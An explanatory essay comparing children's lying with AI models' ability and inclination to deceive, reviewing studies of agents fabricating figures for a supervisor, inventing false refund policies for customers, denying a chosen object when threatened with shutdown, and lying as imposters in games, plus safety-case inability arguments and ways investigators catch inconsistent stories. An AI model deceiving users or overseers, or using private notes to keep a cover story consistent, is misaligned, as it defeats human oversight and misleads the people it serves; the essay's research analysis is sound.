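A liar may not need to choose the details of a lie in advance. A hangman host who keeps switching words can't be caught within a single game, as long as some word still fits the board. Similarly, the agent can invent each detail of its cover story when the user asks for it, as long as the detail fits everything it has already said.

Someone who answers questions about a secret object without having picked one has more to check each time, because every new answer has to fit all the earlier ones. Someone who has picked an elephant only has to compare the elephant with the next question. Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini never did.

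They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed hidden choice, but another of their tests casts doubt on this. When they told GPT-4o what the object was before every question, it still finished only 21% of the games without contradicting itself. When they also gave it a list ranking all the objects by weight, size and other properties, it finished 27.5%. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had some other cause, perhaps simple comparison errors that were bound to happen somewhere in 250 questions.

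Improvising also exposes an AI to a test that can't be used on a child. An investigator with access to the system can copy a conversation, as Baldelli and colleagues did, and ask the same question in each copy. If the agent is inventing its excuse on the spot, it may blame a software update in one copy and a colleague in another. Private notes would protect the agent by giving every copy the same story, but the investigator might find them.

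### Is there a truth to hold back?

A child who has peeked has to stop herself from saying "drum", but a language model may have nothing comparable to suppress. Developers first train it to continue all kinds of text, including novels, propaganda and honest mistakes, and then train it to play a helpful and mostly truthful assistant. On the role-play view, a model that lies on request has switched to a different character, who may give the false answer as naturally as the assistant gives the true one.

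Some evidence suggests that lying does take an extra step. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers switched off attention heads one at a time in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. (Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier in the text to the word the model is working on.) Of the 84 heads in three of the model's layers, only a few made much difference to its ability to lie. This would fit with a few components steering the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given. But the model was instructed to lie, so the result may not apply to a model that deceives without being told to.

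If an AI has a default answer, it may be the most familiar one rather than the true one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), 11 models had to use words with newly assigned meanings. The usual meanings interfered, and the interference was greater when the original association was stronger. It should therefore be harder for a model to deny a well-known fact than to deny having deleted an obscure file, much as people find it hardest to lie about well-practised truths.

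If a model has to override the truth, lying might also take it longer. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who doesn't care what's true. Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions many times, and the researchers measured the length of its reasoning text. All three models wrote more when playing the liar than when playing the truth-teller.

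This looks like the delay that psychologists find in human liars, but the result for the third role undermines the comparison. Somebody who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out or suppress it, so the researchers predicted that this role would take the least reasoning. It took more reasoning than telling the truth did. The extra text may come from having to follow an odd instruction, in which case it isn't evidence of suppressing the truth.

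*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is a more stable state for language models than deception. The researchers asked models for advice on dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. When the researchers reworded a dilemma or had the model answer it again, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

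Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers each time. If ten honest answers become deceptive, ten deceptive ones must become honest to keep the totals the same. So 50% of the deceptive answers changed, but only 12.5% of the honest ones. Whichever answer is rarer will look less stable by this measure.

Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They interrupted a small model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for its answer. The model stayed with a deceptive answer for fewer sentences in a row than with an honest one, even in a sample with equal numbers of changes in each direction. That could make it harder for a model to sustain a lie, but these models were recommending deception to somebody else and had no false statement of their own to defend.

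### How well models suppress a tempting answer

A liar sometimes has to avoid the most obvious answer. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models written versions of psychological tests and compared the results with published data on people. In their version of the Stroop task, the models had to name a colour label and ignore a conflicting colour word. The conflict raised the models' error rate by 37 percentage points, compared with 5 for people.

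Larger models did much better. Among the nine largest, the extra errors were about 4 points above the human figure, a gap that could be due to chance. Another test required responding to one colour and doing nothing for any other. People responded when they shouldn't have about 21% of the time, and the nine largest models never did. But people had to react quickly and the models didn't, so this doesn't show that the models have more self-control.

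The same study found that models did worse than people on false-belief stories (77% correct compared with 98%), though the gap was smaller for the largest models. There is less evidence on planning. De Langis and colleagues tested a related skill with a card-sorting game in which the rule changed without warning. Players had to notice the change and try something else, as a liar must when an excuse stops working. The six models sorted between 27% and 44% of the cards correctly, while people usually manage 70–80%. But the researchers didn't let the models reason before answering, which a model would need to do to plan.

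### Similar mistakes with different causes

Models that make the same mistakes as people don't necessarily have the same limits. The n-back task, which psychologists treat as a test of working memory, shows why. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a certain number of places back. People get worse as that number rises, and they often fall for lures, which are matching letters one place too early or too late.

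*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports the same pattern in 15 fairly small models. The models had to say whether each letter matched the one two places back. They typically accepted 79% of the lures, which matched a letter in a neighbouring position instead, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Every letter was still in the model's input, so forgetting can't explain these errors.

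Gong then used a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity. The classifier could usually tell a lure from a real match, and it correctly identified 95% of the lures the model had mistaken for matches. So the model contained the information it needed but didn't use it. Making the model focus more narrowly on the right letter hardly helped, but weakening its internal record of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons.

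*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes similar failures to standard models having no mechanism for selectively inhibiting old information. That is probably too strong, since a model can learn to give an old item almost no weight. But Gong's result suggests that interference can be a bigger problem than storage. A lying model might likewise represent that it isn't supposed to know about the drum, and still say "drum".

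Some failures have a simpler cause. According to *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), weak models often seem to misunderstand the instructions, consistently comparing each letter with one the wrong number of places back. Gong checked for this and found it in only 14 of 90 cases, so it can't explain most of the errors in Gong's own study.

There is also little reason to think that "working memory" refers to a single ability in language models. Scores on digit span and the n-back task had a correlation of 0.32 in the human data that Hou and colleagues used, but only 0.08 across the 54 models. Sorting all the tests into the usual psychological categories didn't reliably predict a model's scores better than sorting them at random.

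A model's score on a test designed for people is therefore a poor guide to whether it could sustain a lie. A better test would give the model something to hide and then question it, as Alloway and colleagues questioned children about the back of the quiz card. The result would still depend on what else the model could use, since the same model might reveal the lie in an ordinary chat but keep its story consistent if it had somewhere private to write.

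## How AI systems deceive over many turns

A child in the peeking game usually faces one or two follow-up questions, but an AI agent may have to answer dozens. Suppose an agent that is hiding a deleted file has a 2% chance of giving itself away with each answer, whatever it has said before. The chance that its story survives *n* questions is then

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which comes to about 36% for 50 questions. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 50, the agent would need to slip only about once in 500 answers.

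This calculation treats the answers as independent, which isn't realistic. Some stories are easier to keep up than others, so slips will cluster in certain conversations. Later answers also have to agree with more earlier ones, which should make them riskier. And a slip ruins the lie only if somebody notices it. The table shows how much these things could matter, using invented risks:

| Assumption | Survives 10 questions | Survives 50 | Survives 100 |
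|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk with every answer | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| No risk in half of all conversations, 4% per answer in the rest | 83% | 56% | 51% |
| 0.1% risk of contradicting each earlier answer | 96% | 29% | 1% |
| 2% risk with every answer, but the user notices one slip in four | 95% | 78% | 61% |

How long an agent can sustain a lie depends partly on the questioner. A determined questioner makes it harder by returning to any answer that sounded odd, although the agent can often just repeat what it said before.

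### A long project with a suspicious supervisor

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a long piece of work to see whether models would deceive without being told to. One model, the performer, played a consultant to a start-up. It had 14 linked tasks, from analysing the market to planning a product launch, and had to build on its own earlier reports. A second model, the supervisor, read each attempt, gave feedback and decided whether the work was good enough. The performer had up to three attempts at each task.

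On about half of the tasks, the researchers introduced an event that put pressure on the performer. For example, the sales team might demand bold claims to win a $1 million contract while the compliance team threatened to block those claims. Each event came in four versions, from low to critical pressure. The performer had no general instruction to lie, although in one example event a chief executive directed the consultants to exaggerate.

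After each attempt, the supervisor updated its trust in the performer's honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort with the working relationship. At the end of the project, a third model, the auditor, reviewed every attempt with access to the whole history. It decided whether each one was deceptive and, if so, whether the performer had made something up, concealed something or answered evasively.

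Xu and colleagues tested 11 models, with 20 complete projects each. The auditor found deception in between 21% and 79% of a model's attempts, and most of it consisted of made-up information. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Attempts with deception | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
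| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79% | −0.90 |

Models that deceived more usually earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.80 across all 11 averages. But o3 deceived nearly twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, and the supervisor still trusted o3 more. gpt-oss-120b deceived almost as often as DeepSeek V3-0324 but lost far less trust. o3 and gpt-oss-120b may have been better at deceiving, so that the supervisor missed more of what they made up. But the supervisor's instructions also allowed it to lower its trust because of consistently poor work, so these two models may just have done better work.

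All 11 models came out between November 2024 and August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The figures also depend on the task. When the researchers had three of the models plan a hackathon instead, o4-mini's rate rose from 31% to 56% and GPT-4o's from 64% to 89%.

The auditor found more deception when given the full history than when shown only the step right after each event. Across the four models reviewed both ways, the share of attempts judged deceptive was 7.1 percentage points higher on average with the full history, and for GPT-4o it rose from 51% to 64%. Some false statements become obvious only when compared with an earlier one. But an auditor with more to read also has more chances to find something suspicious, so some of the extra cases could be false alarms. Three people labelled 155 of the attempts, and the auditor agreed with them fairly well (a kappa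 of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That supports the auditor's judgement in general, though not specifically on the extra cases.

The models that needed more attempts to finish also deceived more often (correlation 0.72). Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and so deceive it. But the causation could easily run the other way. The supervisor was instructed not to accept work in which it found serious deception, so being caught would itself make a project longer.

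The researchers describe some of the behaviour as a "chain of deception", but their examples look more like separate falsehoods than one story that a model keeps up. In one, Qwen3-235B cited documents from an earlier task without saying where they came from, and the supervisor accepted this. In the next task, it stated that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason, a figure that appeared nowhere in its files and didn't help to maintain the first falsehood.

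In another example, the supervisor asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which round a document came from whenever it cited an earlier one. Two tasks later, the model wrote that it had "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability" and then left out the round again in the same report, which the supervisor noticed. The claim was easy to disprove because the supervisor could see the evidence against it. Gemini had failed to work out what its listener knew, rather than lost track of a complicated story.

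### Whether the model knows the truth, and whether anyone checks

The invented 33% might not be a lie, because models also make up figures when they have nothing to gain. The auditor was supposed to count a falsehood as deception only if the model plausibly meant to mislead someone for an advantage, but the researchers largely inferred this motive from the pressure they had put the model under.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with this problem by first testing whether a model can answer correctly. The researchers gave 18 models a company's policy and a customer's record, then asked a neutral question, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund. Only models that answered correctly went on to the scored conversation, where they played the company's agent for up to ten turns with a customer. In one condition, the agent's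 private instructions gave it a business reason to deny the refund but didn't mention lying. In another, the instructions told it to deny the refund and give a false explanation.

With only the business reason, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in about 53% of cases. Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies in each type of business involved a false policy, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages. Such lies are risky because the customer, played by another model, could look the policy up.

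The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. A trusting customer was less likely to check. The table covers the 11 models that lied most often:

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a lie, business reason only | about 38% | about 38% |
| Lies the customer caught, business reason only | 72% | 32% |
| Cases with a lie, told to lie | about 91% | about 91% |
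| Lies the customer caught, told to lie | 95% | 57% |

The agents looked much better at lying when they faced a trusting customer, although their own abilities hadn't changed. They lied just as often to suspicious customers, so they don't seem to have adjusted to the risk of getting caught. They may not have been able to, since they weren't told how much the customer trusted them and could judge it only from the conversation.

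Customers caught a larger share of the lies that agents told on instruction. This may be because the instructions demanded an explanation, which gives a customer something to check, unlike a bare refusal. These lies also involved false policies more often. In both conditions, agents again struggled most to allow for what the customer could find out. The researchers recorded whether the customer caught a lie, not whether the agent's false statements were consistent, so an agent that changed its excuse halfway through could still count as successful.

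### Misleading a listener who believes everything

A conversation can also leave someone with false beliefs even when each message sounds harmless. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to measure this by tracking what the listener believed. In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a small house in a noisy neighbourhood, with a garage and a basement but no backyard. The other tasks were giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation, and bargaining over books, hats and balls.

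Let D be the number of features that the buyer is wrong about, and *n* the number of messages the seller sends. The researchers' measure, which they call belief misalignment, is

(D at the end − D at the start) / n

A positive score means that the seller left the buyer with more false beliefs than she started with. Across 60 conversations, this score had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive each conversation was, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages.

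The formula can miss outright lies, though. Suppose the buyer starts out assuming that the house is small and noisy, with no garage, basement or backyard. She is wrong only about the garage and the basement. The seller truthfully tells her about both, then falsely says that the house is big and the neighbourhood quiet. The buyer is still wrong about two things, so the score is zero, even though half of what the seller said was false.

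Without any instruction to deceive, the eight models deceived the listener in about 26% of their turns. This figure seems to come from the simpler method, in which another model judged each message, because it matches the average of that method's rates for the four tasks, which ranged from 12% for nutrition advice to 40% for bargaining.

The average belief misalignment was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is harder to interpret because the original formula gives negative scores when a listener ends up better informed. If the researchers rescaled the scores in the simplest way, 0.5 would mean no overall change, and 0.41 would mean that listeners' beliefs became slightly more accurate on average.

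The bargaining task produced the most messages that the judge considered deceptive, but the least belief misalignment. Abdulhai and colleagues take the low misalignment as a sign that models are worse at deception that needs planning than at persuasive wording. Most of the models also bargained badly, so their lies may just have had little effect.

Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably make them more honest. On the house task, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a deception score of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the version without that training. On nutrition advice, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.33 and the other 0.52. Perhaps the version without instruction tuning scored lower on the house task because it wasn't persuasive enough to mislead anyone.

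The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make a smaller Llama model more honest as a seller. They rewarded it at the end of each conversation for leaving the buyer with fewer false beliefs. These are some of the results:

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
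| Trained on a filtered set of conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The headline figure is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. Compared with the model before training, the reduction is about 74%. The researchers report no significant sacrifice in performance, but success at the task fell by about a quarter. Some loss is to be expected, since a buyer who wants a big, quiet house has no reason to visit this one once she knows the truth. Training on filtered conversations reduced deception less but barely lowered task success. Telling a larger Llama model to be honest didn't work at all, and the model scored 0.75 for deception.

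These results cover only the house task, and the researchers measured success with the same score they had used as the reward. A model could therefore learn to score well without becoming more honest in ways the score doesn't capture, such as keeping its claims consistent. Because the formula uses only the buyer's first and last beliefs, a seller who calls the street quiet, then lively, then quiet again can get the same score as one who always calls it quiet. The buyer also wasn't looking for lies, so the experiment shows that models can mislead a trusting buyer over about a dozen turns, but not that they can defend a false account.

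### Looking for contradictions

Players in hidden-role games have a reason to be suspicious of each other. In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. But a model can win without lying well. In *WOLF* (2025), the werewolves won 70 of 100 games. The other players flagged 60% of the werewolves' statements as deceptive, but also 50% of the villagers' and 62% of those by the seer, who is on the villagers' side. The werewolves may have won mainly because the villagers were poor at judging who was honest.

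A suspicious way of talking doesn't prove that somebody is lying. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 statements by 12 models in Chinese versions of Werewolf. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty than villagers did. The researchers didn't check whether any statement was true, so they couldn't tell whether the werewolves contradicted themselves.

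False statements are easier to spot when players have to announce their next move. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about competing for resources said they would do with what they did on the next turn. The two didn't match in 44% of cases when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% when they did. In most mismatches, an agent announced an attack and then either didn't attack or attacked someone else. At most about 2% of declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. The mismatches may not all be lies, since an agent that changed its mind would produce them too. None of them requires an agent to keep up a false story over many turns.

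*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions directly. A model had to choose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and stick to it while answering yes-or-no questions. After a few questions that ruled nothing out, the researchers copied the conversation, much as Baldelli and colleagues did with hangman, and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted a model as deceptive if it said "no" in every copy.

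Nobody told the models to lie, and the rules explicitly said to keep the same object. None of the three models denied every object when there was no penalty for losing. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3-235B denied every object in 42% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, and GPT-4o in none. The exact rates depend on the choice of lists. The researchers played each list in every possible order, so a single list of five planets accounts for about 40% of the games.

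Forgetting a hidden choice was the problem in the number-guessing experiment, but it can't easily explain the effect of the threat. The models in this game had to write down their chosen object in every reply, and they had no trouble when nothing was at stake.

But a model can deny every object in two ways. It can write "apple" as its choice and still say "no" when the user asks about apples, or it can switch to "pear" in that copy and truthfully say that its current choice isn't an apple. Both count as deception. Either way, the model says "no" once in each copy and never has to defend that answer, so the experiment is good at detecting a false denial but doesn't test whether the model can keep one up.

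Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely their answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them if challenged. When the models answered deceptively, they often rated the answer as probably false but claimed they could defend it. They still rated these answers as unlikely to be true when the researchers showed them the question and answer in a new conversation. A user might therefore detect a lie by opening a second chat and asking whether the answer is true. The researchers didn't test whether the models would actually defend their answers when challenged.

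An interrogation is a better test of that. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026), 33 people played a detective who questions a kidnapping suspect for 20 minutes. Llama 3.1 70B played the suspect and was meant to withhold information or lie. Each person played two versions of the game. In one, a single model had the whole story in its instructions and had to decide for itself what to reveal.

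In the other version, the researchers wrote the suspect's true and false statements in advance and divided the work among three copies of the model. One chose which statement the suspect could make next, another turned it into dialogue, and the third checked whether the player now had that information. The software recorded what had been revealed. Players could catch the suspect by matching two contradictory statements, such as a claim not to know the victim and a later admission about the kidnapping.

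This arrangement completely prevented the suspect from confessing too early and reduced serious made-up details by 65%. Players rated the suspect's memory about the same in both versions, which suggests that the single model's main problem was holding back the truth and sticking to the written story, not remembering the conversation. These ratings are only a rough guide because the players didn't know the story and couldn't always tell when the suspect made something up.

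The comparison doesn't show which part of the setup helped. The two versions used different stories, and only one had a visible board of clues and fixed stages. The software prevented a proper confession until the end of the fourth stage, however badly the model lied. The suspect's false account was more stable, but people had written it, and the program controlled when each part could be revealed.

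## Being unable to lie and being unwilling to lie

A single truthful answer doesn't show whether someone was unable to lie or unwilling to. Their capacity to lie depends on abilities such as inhibitory control and working memory, while their disposition is how inclined they are to lie in a particular situation.

According to Jarrett, Evans and Lee attributed the honesty of the two-year-olds in their peeking study to "fragile executive functioning skills" and not to moral purity. This fits how quickly the honesty disappears, since nine of the ten peekers approaching their fourth birthday lied. But a lack of capacity can't explain honesty at every age, because most schoolchildren are able to say "no", yet some of those who peek still confess. In Evans and Lee's study of 8- to 16-year-olds, executive function was related to how sophisticated the lies were, but not to who lied.

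A better test is to change children's disposition, leave their capacity alone and see whether they lie less.

### Promising to tell the truth

Most North American courts used to require a child to show that she knew what a lie was and to promise to tell the truth before she could testify. Talwar, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors*, tested whether either requirement made three- to seven-year-olds more honest in the peeking game. In one experiment, after the child had had a chance to peek, the researchers either asked her to promise to tell the truth or discussed a story about a girl who eats a sweet against her teacher's orders and denies it.

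Of the 71 peekers who discussed Katy, 75% lied, compared with 59% of the 66 who made the promise. In an earlier experiment with no promise or discussion, 80% of peekers lied.

A promise made just before the question is very unlikely to have weakened a child's memory or self-control, so it must have changed what the child wanted to do. The effect came from the children aged four to seven, of whom 81% lied after the discussion and 63% after the promise. About half of the three-year-olds lied either way. Perhaps a promise makes little difference to children who can barely lie, but only 29 three-year-olds peeked.

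Knowing that lying is wrong didn't make children honest. Most said that Katy should own up, and many of them then lied about having peeked themselves. In one experiment, liars were better than confessors at recognising that Katy had lied.

Jarrett (2010), in *Asking children and teenagers to promise to tell the truth actually works*, describes a similar experiment in which Evans and Lee questioned the same young people twice. Just over a hundred 8- to 16-year-olds took a quiz for a $10 prize. Two questions were impossible, such as who invented the hairbrush, and 54% looked at the answers. When the experimenter asked about it, 84% of those who had looked lied. After they discussed lying and promised to tell the truth, 65% lied. In a second experiment, with 41 participants and no promise, the share who lied fell from 82% to 79%, a net change of about one person. The participants' capacity to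 lie can't have changed much during an interview.

Promises may reduce lying even when nobody could catch the liar. *Promises found to reduce cheating in large study of adolescents* (Leigh, 2020) describes a study of 640 Indian 10- to 14-year-olds. Each player silently chose a position in a box of 16 dice, shook the box and reported the number on the die there. High numbers won prizes, and a player could switch to a better die without anyone knowing. Those who had promised to be truthful cheated less, measured by how far their reports exceeded chance. Cheating in this game takes almost no skill, because there are no follow-up questions and no single report can give the player away.

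The age at which promises start to reduce lying is less clear. *Encouraging Honesty* (2023) tested several techniques on Canadian children aged three to eight. According to Medical Xpress' *Research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024), promising reduced lying among seven- and eight-year-olds, while looking in a mirror and saying their name and age worked better for three- and four-year-olds. Younger children seem to understand promises, since *Cheating and the effect of promises in Indian and German children* (2023) cites evidence that German children keep them from the age of three.

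### Stories about honesty

*Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (2025) tested whether a short story could have the same effect. The researchers randomly assigned 108 five- and six-year-olds, all of whom peeked, to hear one of three stories before the question:

| Story | Confessed |
|---|---|
| A boy admits picking flowers, and his uncle praises him | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| A boy lies about walnuts, and his father punishes him | 5 of 36 (14%) |
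| A man gets up early to practise with a sword | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The flower story raised the odds of confessing about sixfold compared with the sword story, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6-fold to 24-fold. In a second experiment, the experimenter told every child that she would be happy if they told the truth. Among the peekers, 37% of those who had also heard the flower story confessed, compared with 14% of those who had heard no story. But moral stories don't always work. The paper cites a Romanian study that found no effect, and one from Singapore that found an effect at ages three and four but not at five and six.

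Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, studied 160 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. After hearing how George Washington's father praised him for admitting to cutting down a cherry tree, 79% of children were honest, compared with 43% after "The Tortoise and the Hare". "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" had no clear effect. These percentages include children who hadn't peeked and said so, so they aren't confession rates. Every child, including those in the comparison group, had also made a sort of promise by agreeing to tell the truth before the question.

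These experiments show that some children who lie could have been honest, but they don't show that the honest children acted on principle. A girl who has just heard about the uncle's praise may confess because she expects praise too. In the activation–decision–construction model, the story changes the outcomes she weighs. If she confesses for that reason, her honesty may last only as long as she expects to gain from it.

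### Self-control can also reduce lying

As children grow up, they can become more able to lie but less willing to. In *Truthful but Misleading*, 51 of 79 schoolchildren cheated by peeking, and 42 of those 51 lied about it. Both cheating and lying were less common among the older children, who were presumably at least as capable of lying. But *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) found that younger children, between four and eight, were more likely to lie and to maintain the lie the older they were.

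Better executive function might contribute to both trends, since children with good self-control have less to cover up. Launeanu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 496 children with an average age of about seven. They found that older children broke fewer rules and that inhibitory control statistically accounted for at least part of the difference.

### "It lies clumsily, so it is honest"

People could make two mistakes about AI by confusing capacity with disposition. One is to conclude that a system is honest because it lies badly. The table shows what a tester would see in each case:

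| | Inclined to lie | Not inclined to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Able to lie well | A consistent false story | True answers |
| Unable to lie well | Clumsy lies, or true answers by accident | True answers |

Clumsy lies appear only in the left-hand column, so they are evidence against honesty. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two "imposters" secretly kill the other players and deny it in meetings. One imposter, played by the small model Qwen3.5-9B, defended itself by announcing, "I am James, I am the Imposter". Other imposters running on the same model mentioned "pretending to work on a mission" and coordinating an alibi. These slips are like that of the child who denies peeking and then explains that the toy is red "because I saw it". They aren't signs of honesty, but they are weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, because the game required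 the imposters to deceive.

A system that never lies in testing is harder to judge. Suppose that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is inclined to lie. If it is inclined and able, it will lie in 60% of tests, and if it is inclined but hardly able, in 5%. (These numbers are invented.) After one test with no lie, the chance that an able system is inclined to lie is

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

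For the system that can hardly lie, 0.95 replaces 0.40 and the answer is 49%, so the tester has learned almost nothing. Truthful answers are good evidence of an honest disposition only when the system could have lied.

### Arguing that a system is safe because it can't

A developer may not need to know a system's disposition if the system is too weak to do harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four kinds of argument that it can rest on: the system can't cause serious harm, controls stop it, it reliably chooses not to, or other AI systems have verified that it won't. The claim that it can't is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out how to make one, and its steps could apply to lying like this:

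1. Experts work out how a system could cause unacceptable harm by lying, for example by hiding altered accounts from an auditor for months.
2. They design easier tasks that any system capable of this should be able to do, such as hiding one deleted file through 50 questions.
3. Developers train the system on those tasks, and it still fails.

The argument also assumes that the training brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system doesn't become more capable while people are using it, and that the experts are about as good at thinking of harmful strategies as the system and its users are.

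All three are doubtful for lying. A model that fails at hangman with only the public conversation may succeed once it has private notes, so adding a notes file after the tests could invalidate the argument. A model's settings matter too. When Ahn and colleagues made GPT-5-mini reason for longer, its win rate as an imposter fell from 58% to 21% because it kept waiting for a chance to kill unseen. Anyone who tested only the longer setting would have underestimated the model. The experts may also overlook simple strategies. Saying "I have no record of that file" takes very little skill and could do a lot of harm if nobody checks.

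Even a sound inability argument can soon expire. If a system has the same chance of a slip with every answer, its chance of getting through 50 questions rises quickly as slips become rarer:

| Chance of a slip per answer | Survives 50 questions |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% |

A developer could reasonably say that the system at the top of the table can't keep up the lie, but after its slip rate has halved three times, it usually can.

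It is still reasonable to take some reassurance from inability. Tests of what a system can do are easier to interpret than tests of what it is inclined to do, provided that the system really tries. They also don't require anyone to trust it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers were relying mainly on inability to argue that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* considered such arguments reasonable at the time, but warned that systems would eventually cross the danger thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a system won't use its abilities to cause serious harm, at a time when a mistake would do the most damage.

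If thorough testing shows that an AI system can't sustain a particular deception, there is reason to worry less about that system in that setting. But this isn't a reason to trust the next version, and it isn't evidence that the system is honest.

Some arguments that an AI is unable to do something are really about whether it is unwilling. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a model's trained refusals among the internal limits on what it can do. But a model that refuses to write something harmful may still be able to write it, and different training or a clever prompt might get it to do so.

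### "It could sustain a lie, so it will"

A system's ability to lie does not prove that it will. Some 8- to 16-year-olds lied at first, then told the truth after promising to do so.

Ahn and colleagues compared how often 12 models won as imposters with their scores on MASK, an honesty test. The more honest models won slightly less often (correlation −0.16), but with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45. Two models with similar honesty scores, Gemma 4 26B and Kimi K2.5, won 37% and 67% of their games. Winning also depends on killing without witnesses, so it's only a rough measure of skill at lying. The results don't rule out a strong link, but they don't support the idea that skilled deceivers must be dishonest elsewhere.

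### Separating honesty from knowledge

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts what it apparently believes. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is based on a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first pressured the model to say something false about the fact, for instance in a press statement. They then asked about the fact several times without pressure, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a lie only if what the model said under pressure contradicted that belief, and not if it avoided the question or had no consistent belief.

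A model that sincerely gets the poverty rate wrong is therefore inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that most lied in more than a third of cases. The ten rates they list range from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. As a check, they later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 84% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about facts but to lie more. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models more often have consistent beliefs to contradict. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in 50% of cases and the larger one in 90%, their overall lying rates will be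 25% and 45%.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) avoids this by counting only cases where the researchers could identify the model's belief. Most of the models it compared scored around 45% for honesty, but gpt-oss-120b scored 88%. This gap suggests that training matters a great deal.

Researchers can also change a model's honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 54% to as much as 81%. Steering is roughly like asking a child to promise to tell the truth, since it presumably left the model's knowledge unchanged. But MASK mostly tests single false statements, so the result doesn't show whether steering would stop a model from defending a lie it had already told.

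### Whether more capable models are more honest

Results from 2026 are mixed, partly because researchers use "honesty" to mean different things. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared models' scores for reasoning and truthfulness. Among eight small models, those that reasoned better were less truthful (a correlation of −0.99), but among larger models from several families, the two scores rose together (correlations above 0.78). The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can do better on it just by knowing more, so these results aren't evidence about lying.

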